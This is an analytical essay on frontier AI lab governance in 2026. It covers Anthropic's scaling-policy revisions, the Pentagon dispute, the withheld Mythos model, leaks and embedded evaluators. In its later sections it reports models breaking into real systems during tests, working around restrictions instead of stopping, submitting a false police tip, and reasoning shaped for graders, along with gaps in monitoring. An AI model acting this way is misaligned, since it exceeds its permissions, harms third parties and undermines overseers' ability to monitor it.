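Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to support it. They reasoned that Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and that an honest policy was better than one it would break or use the exception to avoid. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had given up on hard commitments, but he similarly thought doing so openly showed more integrity than silently breaking them later.

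The non-binding Roadmap has produced some results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal to build an internal system at least as good at defeating Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons safeguards as all the outsiders the company pays to try. Anthropic met the goal in October 2026, almost three months early. A public target can evidently get safety work done without the threat of a pause, at least when the work does not require anyone to slow down.

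### The case that each step was a rationalisation

Critics say that Anthropic had a respectable reason for every step, and that every step helped it keep up with its rivals. Zarkesh argues that the altruistic case for keeping Anthropic ahead made compromises on safety easier to justify. He says it also gives staff a motive to think badly of competitors, because a more charitable view would make their own work harder to defend. He does not accuse his former colleagues of bad faith. He writes that he recognised the extent of his own motivated reasoning only after leaving, and he gives Anthropic credit for costly decisions in 2026.

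The critic who answered Karnofsky says that Anthropic employees used the RSP to excuse the loss of an earlier limit. When he complained that the company had broken its word about not advancing the frontier, they told him that any such promise had been vague and that he should hold Anthropic to the RSP instead. He says they told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied Anthropic to the mast, as Odysseus was tied to resist the Sirens. Some said that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. He thought that level of security was unachievable, and says that almost every employee he told dismissed his view.

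Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whom he quoted, replied that he had only been pointing out that the text made clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger added that his case for such policies had always depended on governments turning them into law. Karnofsky says he had similar hopes and never expected the policies to lead to a substantial voluntary pause. But he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, and Williams and Freund fault the company for failing to correct that impression.

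Karnofsky mentions a fair amount of discussion inside Anthropic about whether the Roadmap would motivate people as strongly as the threat of a delay had. Zarkesh lists the pause commitment among the safety policies that gave way to competition, and he resigned about six months after Anthropic dropped it. Neither describes an organised attempt by staff to keep the commitment, whereas within three days of losing their chief executive, OpenAI's staff threatened to resign. Anthropic's employees may have found the reasons for the change convincing, or they may have deferred to leaders they trusted. They can report breaches of the policy anonymously, but that channel gives them no say in changes to the policy.

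### Honest updating or drift

A lab that honestly found its rules unworkable would also loosen them, so the direction of change alone cannot settle the matter. Barkett and colleagues proposed looking at what happened just before each revision. Anthropic's change log and the analysis by Williams and Freund make it possible to try this.

| Version | What changed | What came just before |
|---|---|---|
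| 2.0, October 2024 | Up to six months between full tests instead of three; no fixed sixfold buffer; wider exception for rivals' behaviour | Anthropic had finished a round of tests three days late and found that it could not predict the buffer reliably |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Anthropic was about to declare the ASL-3 standard active |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No unilateral pause commitment; no separate threshold for automating an entry-level AI researcher's work | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed that threshold |
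| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | The Trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers; Anthropic states that it remains free to pause | Readers had found version 3.0 unclear about pausing |

Anthropic loosened its rules about when to stop and tightened its rules about disclosure and outside review. It twice relaxed a requirement around the time it would have had to meet it, which looks like drift. But the company also seems to have learned from experience. It found that rushed tests were worse tests, and a large laboratory trial failed to settle whether its models made biological weapons easier to build. Karnofsky had been arguing for the change in version 3.0 since February 2025, so it was not a sudden response to one model.

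Under their test, Barkett and colleagues would count changes that followed competitors' moves as drift. But if the danger depends on what every lab does, a competitor's move is also information about risk, and an honest lab would respond to it.

Anthropic would give better evidence if it wrote down its conditions for stopping before it faced them. Karnofsky says he has a private document about when a unilateral pause would be right, and that he may publish a version of it. If he did, outsiders could see whether Anthropic acted on those conditions when they were met or rewrote them as they came close to being met. Critics have asked for something similar since the 2023 essay, in which Anthropic promised to assume that controlling AI might be extremely hard until it had enough evidence otherwise. They have found no public account of what evidence would lead Anthropic to call for a halt.

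Williams and Freund argue that if collective action is the real obstacle, Anthropic should be lobbying harder for regulation that binds everyone, and that its efforts fall short of what its own reasoning implies. Anthropic's Risk Reports can also be checked against a prediction by Karnofsky, who expected it to be easier to admit danger once an admission no longer triggered a pause. If he is right, Anthropic should at some point publish a finding that embarrasses it.

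The strongest evidence would be a pause that no rule required and that made Anthropic lose its position. In the July 2026 revision of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases its commitments do not cover. ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that the company delayed training its next model that November, so it was still willing to give up some time after it had dropped its promise to do so.

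## Anthropic's costly refusals in 2026: the Pentagon terms and the Mythos model

On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect, ending the company's promise to pause unilaterally. The same day, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei three days to remove the last limits on how the US military could use Claude. Amodei refused. Six weeks later, Anthropic kept its most capable model, Mythos, off the market because of the damage it could do to other people's software. Both decisions put a lot of money at risk, but neither required Anthropic to stop building better models.

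### The two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the resulting lawsuits, sets out the undisputed facts of what followed. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, and its terms already permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It insisted on keeping its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, which had always been in its military terms.

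In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) defended the two limits on different grounds. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to pick and attack targets with no human involved. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A contract allowing every lawful use would therefore allow this kind of surveillance, which Anthropic thought the law should forbid.

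Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. The two sides were arguing about who would decide what those words covered. Anthropic could rely only on the contract, because it cannot see the military's prompts or shut down a model it has delivered. Shortly before the deadline, the Pentagon sent compromise wording, which an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) would let the military disregard the safeguards "at will". The Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, complained that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception.

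When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert government systems. As an alternative, he threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. On 26 February, he announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

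The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

### What the refusal cost

Amodei had heard the threats before he refused, so he knew Anthropic could lose more than a single contract. Anthropic later told the court that the full measures could cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted the company because they were worried about the designation. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a rival's model in its work for the US Food and Drug Administration.

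The confirmed losses are much smaller than the feared ones, partly because on 26 March the California court suspended the measures it was reviewing. Amodei may also have expected to reach a deal. On 4 March, after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language, commenting "I think we are very close here".

Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI, which got classified work that might otherwise have gone to Claude, but it kept its researchers, computing power and models. Staff who think their lab's technical lead protects everyone could therefore support the refusal without giving up that lead. Amodei's statement mentions a similar earlier sacrifice. He wrote that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and he presented this as defending America's lead in AI.

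### OpenAI's contract and the employee letters

Sam Altman announced OpenAI's own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline. He said it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. The contract nevertheless let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", consistent with existing law and oversight. OpenAI said it would enforce its limits by running its models only in the cloud, where it could operate its own safety systems and check whether the military violated those limits. Anthropic had stricter wording but could not monitor the military's use of Claude as closely.

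Outsiders could not check how well OpenAI's arrangement would work. The Intercept (2026) complained that the company offered no proof, and Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called its claim about surveillance "misleading at best". Altman told staff in a memo that OpenAI was working on additions to the agreement. According to Notebookcheck, the company said after the 2 March revision that military intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement to use its models. OpenAI also said it had told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk.

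The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google, and staff at Google and OpenAI tried to stop their employers from accepting what Anthropic had refused. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 200 of them had signed an open letter by the day of the deadline. The letter urged the companies' leaders to "put aside their differences" and reject the same two uses. An early count in The Decoder gave nearly 50 signatories at OpenAI and 175 at Google. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and the total was close to 900 by 10 March. More than 100 Google AI employees wrote separately to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits.

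Staff from both companies also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, left over the controversy, according to Fortune (2026).

Neither company followed Anthropic. Google later made its own deal with the Pentagon, and a protest letter at the company, which has well over 100,000 employees, drew about 1,000 signatures. Google's staff had more influence in 2018, when the company decided not to renew its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, after employees protested. One person told Fortune (2026) that Google then closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder.

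Many AI researchers outside Anthropic evidently agreed with its two limits. Anthropic's chief executive agreed too, whereas employees at OpenAI and Google were trying to change their leaders' minds. When OpenAI's staff overruled their board in 2023, nearly all of them had signed a letter and Microsoft had offered them jobs. There were only a few dozen signatures in 2026, so Altman had much less reason to worry.

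### Did the staff's beliefs make the refusal possible?

Anthropic told the California court that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". It was suing for violation of its free speech, so it had a legal reason to stress principle. A memo that Amodei sent to employees on 27 February is better evidence of how he justified the decision internally. He wrote that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic partly because it had held its red lines "with integrity", and he dismissed the safety measures in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". Amodei clearly expected his staff to approve of the refusal. Neither source suggests that employees had demanded it, or that he would have given in without their support.

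The refusal could also have helped recruitment, because many researchers do not want to build surveillance tools. This works only if enough researchers are sincere, so recruitment depends on sincere belief even though it is often treated as a rival explanation. Suppose that losing a researcher costs a lab $10 million. Even a chief executive who cared only about profit should then refuse a $100 million contract if accepting it would drive away more than ten researchers. If refusing also put $2 billion of other business at risk, accepting would have to drive away more than 200. These invented figures show why recruitment explains turning down a contract more easily than it explains defying Hegseth's threat.

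Reputation probably mattered too. Amodei had published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against the misuse of AI by democratic governments. If he had given in a month later, customers and staff would have had little reason to believe his other promises. This motive was commercial, but it existed only because Anthropic had already taken a public position that its leaders expected people to value.

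The mission alone did not dictate the refusal. An employee could derive from it a duty to arm the US military or a duty to limit what the military does. Amodei opens his statement by affirming the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies, and says that Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks.

### Two courts, two answers

The government had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. On 27 August, the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The judge found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The government's official case rested on a four-page memo, in which it objected to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than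 any other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential, not for wanting more regulation of AI. He stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

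The judges read some of the same events very differently. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The California judge noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Katsas also cited a dispute over Claude's use in an overseas military operation, which he said had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed. In the California record, that dispute amounted to a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software supplier. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

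The third appeals judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. She had criticised Hegseth's decision as overreach at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

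If the appeals ruling stands, every lab will face greater consequences for future refusals. Developers routinely train models to decline some requests, and Katsas treated that practice as part of the security risk. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* defends this reasoning, arguing that a supplier's power to withhold or alter technology can endanger an operation even if the supplier intends no sabotage. A general does need to know whether a system will work, but a lab now has to expect that the government may punish it for insisting on limits, and a lab with weaker convictions would be less likely to take that risk.

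Anthropic's refusal also did little to prevent the uses it objected to. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) observes that one lab's restraint may hardly matter if another supplies the same capability, and that only the government can reliably stop itself from misusing AI. The refusal did prompt public discussion of the two limits, and OpenAI tightened its own contract within days. Whether that contract prevents anything depends on enforcement that outsiders cannot see.

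### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic described it as "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting weaknesses in existing software. Anyone who could use it freely might break into systems before their owners had repaired them. Anthropic therefore gave a group of companies access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws first. WaveSpeed lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the members.

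Anthropic briefed senior US officials before anyone outside the company could use Mythos, and later gave government partners access. According to news reports cited in the California ruling, the National Security Agency and NASA started using the model around mid-April. Less than two months earlier, Trump had told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

Many customers would have paid for Mythos Preview, which was far better than anything Anthropic sold. It solved 93.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of practical programming, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best model until then. On problems from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Mythos Preview scored 97.6% and Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. Anthropic has not published an estimate of the revenue it gave up by holding the model back, and the loss turned out to be a delay of about two months.

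Several commercial reasons could also explain the decision. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, has some sympathy for cynics who regard Anthropic's warnings as marketing. Calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises how good it is. Thompson (2026) adds in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that labs lack the computing power to meet demand, and that competitors copy new models by training on their outputs. Restricting access would have eased both problems. Still, after trying the public version of the model, he accepted that a cautious release was justified.

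The evidence that shared belief caused the decision to withhold Mythos is weaker than in the Pentagon dispute. No account describes employees pressing for the model to stay private, and Anthropic had fewer reasons to release it than it had to accept the Pentagon's terms. Withholding the model brought no threat of punishment, attracted publicity and strengthened the company's relations with some of the largest firms in the world. Anthropic could also still use Mythos in its own research. Still, the decision shows that a lab near the front of the race would let competitors catch up commercially for a while to reduce a specific danger.

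### The June release and the government's order

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Fable 5, on general sale, with added safeguards to block hacking and sensitive questions about biology. Users who had access to the preview received Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient to offering a public version.

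Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to eventually let users deploy such models safely at scale, so the release did not break a promise. But the company decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough, and it gave customers and competitors no criteria in advance for checking that judgment.

Three days later, on 12 June, the government used export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling the models for all customers. According to the company's notice, which Thompson quotes, officials believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor flaws that were already known. It argued that other public models could find these flaws without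 any bypass, and that no company could prevent every narrow bypass.

Access returned on 1 July, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. The 19-day halt was the government's decision, so it is not an example of restraint by Anthropic. The company's response shows how its standard had changed. In April it had kept the model from the public because of possible misuse, but in June it argued that a safeguard with some known gaps was acceptable. Either better safeguards or a wish to start selling could explain the change. In November the company again stopped releasing new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters.

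### Thompson's argument about sincere belief

Writing about June, Thompson asked why Anthropic released Fable if Mythos was so dangerous, and why it objected when the government restricted Fable. He thinks Anthropic acted as any ambitious company would, and that its staff sincerely saw each step as a safety measure. In his view, this sincerity makes the company so effective and also makes it dangerous.

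Thompson argues that a lab that sells only access to a model will struggle to make a profit, because cheap copies of new models appear soon after release. It also needs to own the products in which people do their work and to learn from the data they produce there. He points out that Anthropic's safety rules tend to help with this. The company began keeping all user data from Fable and Mythos for 30 days, and said it needed the data to catch attempts to get round its safeguards. Thompson can imagine safety later becoming a reason to train on the data too.

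His best example is a restriction on building rival models. When Anthropic launched Fable, it announced that the model would give less effective help to anyone developing a frontier language model, without telling users when this happened. The company expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic and said it did not want to speed up developers who might lack adequate safeguards. Reece (2026) quotes another of Thompson's June articles, which calls cutting off would-be competitors "a hard-nosed but understandable business decision". Thompson wrote that Anthropic's "true believers" saw it as a regrettable safety decision that kept responsible people, meaning themselves, in charge of AGI.

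Thompson contrasts this with OpenAI, where he thinks a conflict between the research lab and the consumer business drove talented people away, many of them to Anthropic. At Anthropic he sees "perfect alignment between talent and mission and business". In terms of Landier and colleagues' model, he is describing loyal implementers. Researchers who might resist a purely commercial order will carry it out if they believe it protects humanity.

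He also thinks the hidden limits strengthened the Pentagon's case by showing that Anthropic was willing to alter a model secretly to suit its own policies. This point is serious because, although Anthropic had shown in court that it could not change a model already installed on military systems, the government still worried that it might build in hidden behaviour beforehand. Anthropic can reply that it disclosed the existence of the limits in its published documentation, and that the military and its cloud providers test each new model before using it.

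The four decisions do not support Thompson's argument equally.

| Decision | Safety reason | Effect on Anthropic's business |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the Pentagon's terms | Unreliable weapons and surveillance that the law fails to limit | Lost government work and risked billions in revenue |
| Withhold Mythos Preview | Give companies time to repair software | Delayed sales for nine weeks, but brought publicity and protected the model from copying |
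| Keep user data for 30 days | Detect attempts to get round safeguards | May put off some customers, but could become valuable for training |
| Secretly limit help with building rival models | Avoid speeding up less careful developers | Hindered competitors |

The Pentagon refusal is the best evidence against Thompson's suggestion that every Anthropic policy happens to suit its business. A company using safety only to enrich itself would have signed the contract, as OpenAI did while claiming to hold the same principles. Thompson could answer that Anthropic refused because it wanted power, in the form of the final say over how others use its models. But Amodei acknowledged that the Pentagon makes military decisions and was free to choose another supplier. Anthropic claimed much less power by refusing to sell on the Pentagon's terms than it would have by trying to control what the Pentagon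 does.

Thompson had argued in an earlier essay that Anthropic must either accept a subordinate position and leave decisions about its models to Congress and the President, or expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei. Gruber (2026) replied that Congress was missing from the dispute. Legislators could set the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons for every lab at once, so that neither Amodei nor Hegseth would have to decide them in a contract. Until Congress does, somebody has to decide without clear legal guidance, and a company that refuses openly and defends itself in court can at least be corrected.

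Thompson's argument is much stronger when the same action serves both safety and profit, as the limits on rival developers did. If staff believe that the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead, hindering competitors looks like a duty, and its profitability gives them no reason to reconsider. Anthropic abandoned the secrecy within six days of launch, after the policy became the most controversial part of the release. Fable would instead pass such requests to an older model and tell the user. Thompson mentions no objection from Anthropic's own staff before the launch, but an outsider might not have heard of one.

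## Secrecy: what a committed staff keeps inside

Critics could object to Fable's hidden limits because Anthropic had disclosed them. Yudkowsky wanted agreement among staff so that they would keep secrets, but it can also lead them to hide failures that outsiders would object to if they knew, as Sagan found in the nuclear forces.

### What a lab has good reason to hide

A lab's most valuable secret is its models' weights. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but the result is a set of files. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Training methods are worth stealing too, because a rival who learns which experiments worked can skip the ones that failed. Staff who think AI is advancing too fast therefore have a reason to publish less.

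Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety information private. Some of it could help malicious users, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Both reasons can apply to the same document, so an outsider can't easily tell which one mattered more.

AI labs face a real threat of theft. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered an internal OpenAI discussion forum in early 2023 and taken details about the design of the company's technology. Organisations that inspect labs are also targets. The non-profit evaluator METR says that in 2026 attackers stole a key it used to access public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses, though it believes they got nothing sensitive.

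### Do committed staff leak less?

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Information. Aschenbrenner had worked on the team studying how to control AI systems more capable than people. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had shared a brainstorming document about safety and security with three outside researchers for feedback, with the sensitive parts removed. He also said he had warned directors that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep out foreign spies, and that this had counted against him. OpenAI denied that his warnings led to his dismissal. The document is not public, so outsiders cannot judge how much he disclosed.

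Aschenbrenner says he shared the document because he took the danger seriously. An employee who fears a catastrophe and thinks her lab is handling the risk badly has a motive to tell outsiders, which an indifferent colleague lacks. OpenAI used exit agreements that barred departing employees from criticising it, so it did not rely on shared belief to keep people quiet.

Anthropic has had leaks as well. In late March 2026 it left a draft announcement of Mythos in a publicly searchable store of files, where Fortune found it. Days later it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic blamed human error both times. The memo in which Amodei dismissed OpenAI's "safety theater" reached The Information within a week. In October a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to Congress became public, though someone outside the company could have leaked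 it.

None of these Anthropic cases involved an employee deliberately passing on weights or training methods, as one would expect if the safety argument were right. But a theft may have gone undetected, and good pay and fear of prosecution also discourage theft. Google has no comparable mission, and in January 2026 a jury convicted one of its former engineers, Linwei Ding, of stealing its AI trade secrets. But Google employs many times more people than Anthropic, so one conviction is weak evidence about the effect of a mission.

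Relying on shared belief to keep secrets gets harder as a lab grows. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of everyone else. If 200 people know it, the chance that at least one of them leaks it that year is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. With 5,000 people, roughly Anthropic's headcount in November, the chance is over 99%. If a shared mission halved each person's chance of leaking, the total would fall only to about 92%. To bring it back to 18%, the mission would have to cut each person's chance from 0.1% to 0.004%.

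Telling only 200 people would achieve the same thing without changing anyone's beliefs. A large lab therefore has to rely on restricting access, but then fewer colleagues can notice a mistake.

### Failures that outsiders heard about late

In April 2023, OpenAI's executives told staff and directors about the hack earlier that year, but did not tell the public or the FBI. Hundreds of employees evidently kept the security failure secret for the 15 months before the news came out. OpenAI's reason for staying silent was that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. Other labs might still have wanted to know that somebody was after their research.

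Anthropic's most embarrassing disclosures are about how its own models behaved. On 30 July 2026 it announced that several of them, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

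The company's explanation then changed. According to a list of complaints by the critic Nathan Calvin, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the faulty set-up "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later retreated from that letter, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

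In a September reassessment, Anthropic called the models' actions misaligned, meaning contrary to what their developers intended. When its researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged that real harm was now more likely. Anthropic added that the models had never strayed from their assigned exercise or tried to hide their actions.

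People who believe they build the most careful models in the industry will find a configuration error easier to accept than a fault in the model. Legal caution could also explain why Congress first received a letter blaming a configuration error.

On 9 October Anthropic reported more unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by government agencies. In most cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes the case that drew the most attention. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, which was supposed to invent and carry out sample tasks on random web pages, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website.

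The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to detectives. The police learned of it when Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, 81 days after Claude had sent it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Claude's instructions had forbidden it to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

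The delay may have happened because staff knew about the tip for weeks and said nothing, or because nobody noticed it. Anthropic's response suggests that poor detection was at least part of the problem, since the company cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". Staff could not have been hiding the tip before they knew about it. The police would probably never have connected the tip with Anthropic if the company had kept quiet, so its staff deserve some credit for reporting it at all.

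Anthropic has volunteered other lapses that outsiders could not have found. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several from the company's August assessment of its own models. In one, agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions. In another, training had exposed models' written reasoning to grading. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to write what graders like, and researchers who read that reasoning for warning signs will then learn less from it. OpenAI also disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour in September, according to Fortune.

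### What the public reports left out

METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports give the best evidence of how the public picture differs from the private one.

The first review concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might automate research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own employees about their use of the model. METR (2026) thought the survey was weak evidence because few people took part and the answer options were too coarse. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that the model was not capable enough, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. A staff that agrees about most things can easily mistake its own opinion for a measurement, as METR's outside review found here.

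Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its argument about misaligned models in eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which are abilities that tests have missed. Another is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally and that Anthropic doesn't know about. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed this argument for METR, using the internal version of the report.

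They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Reassurance on that basis weakens as models become more capable. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

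Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader who saw only the public version would therefore have formed too favourable a view. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since they could show an attacker where the gaps in its monitoring are. It also had the right to veto or redact METR's review, but it let the criticism through without redactions.

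METR's work in November covered a more sensitive subject, how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic wrote publicly and privately in August. In public, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

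The public sentence was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was and how unsure Anthropic was about it. The number matters because one of the two promises to delay that survived in Anthropic's February policy depends on whether a model could double the pace of AI progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but judged that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July.

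Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The safety argument for secrecy is most plausible here, because a description of how AI speeds up research also shows other developers how to do it. But the same evidence would let outsiders judge how close a lab is to recursive self-improvement.

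### Evaluators inside the building

Anthropic and OpenAI are now trying to show outsiders private evidence without publishing all of it. Outside testers used to examine a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage is too late. Some of the worst risks arise while a lab is using a model internally, and many depend on the lab's own procedures. Models can also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, says final tests could not have caught the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, because the behaviour arose much earlier.

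In September, Amodei promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. Six METR staff have since started working inside Anthropic, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that they have company equipment and desks. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR may reveal that material was removed and whether METR's findings depended on it.

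Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agreed, but welcomed the choice of assessors. The terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show how narrow the work is.

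| Evaluator and lab | Access | What it can tell the public |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Its findings, less any redactions, and whether the redactions mattered |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope, looking for models that undermine oversight | Reports on its findings, and the limits OpenAI placed on its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | Its view of how good those tests are |

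Apollo soon needed its right to describe those limits. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might now be unable to determine whether the models can act against users, or whether the safeguards would detect it. The public learned of the restriction within three weeks of the announcement, a clear improvement on 15 months, but publicity alone does not restore the access.

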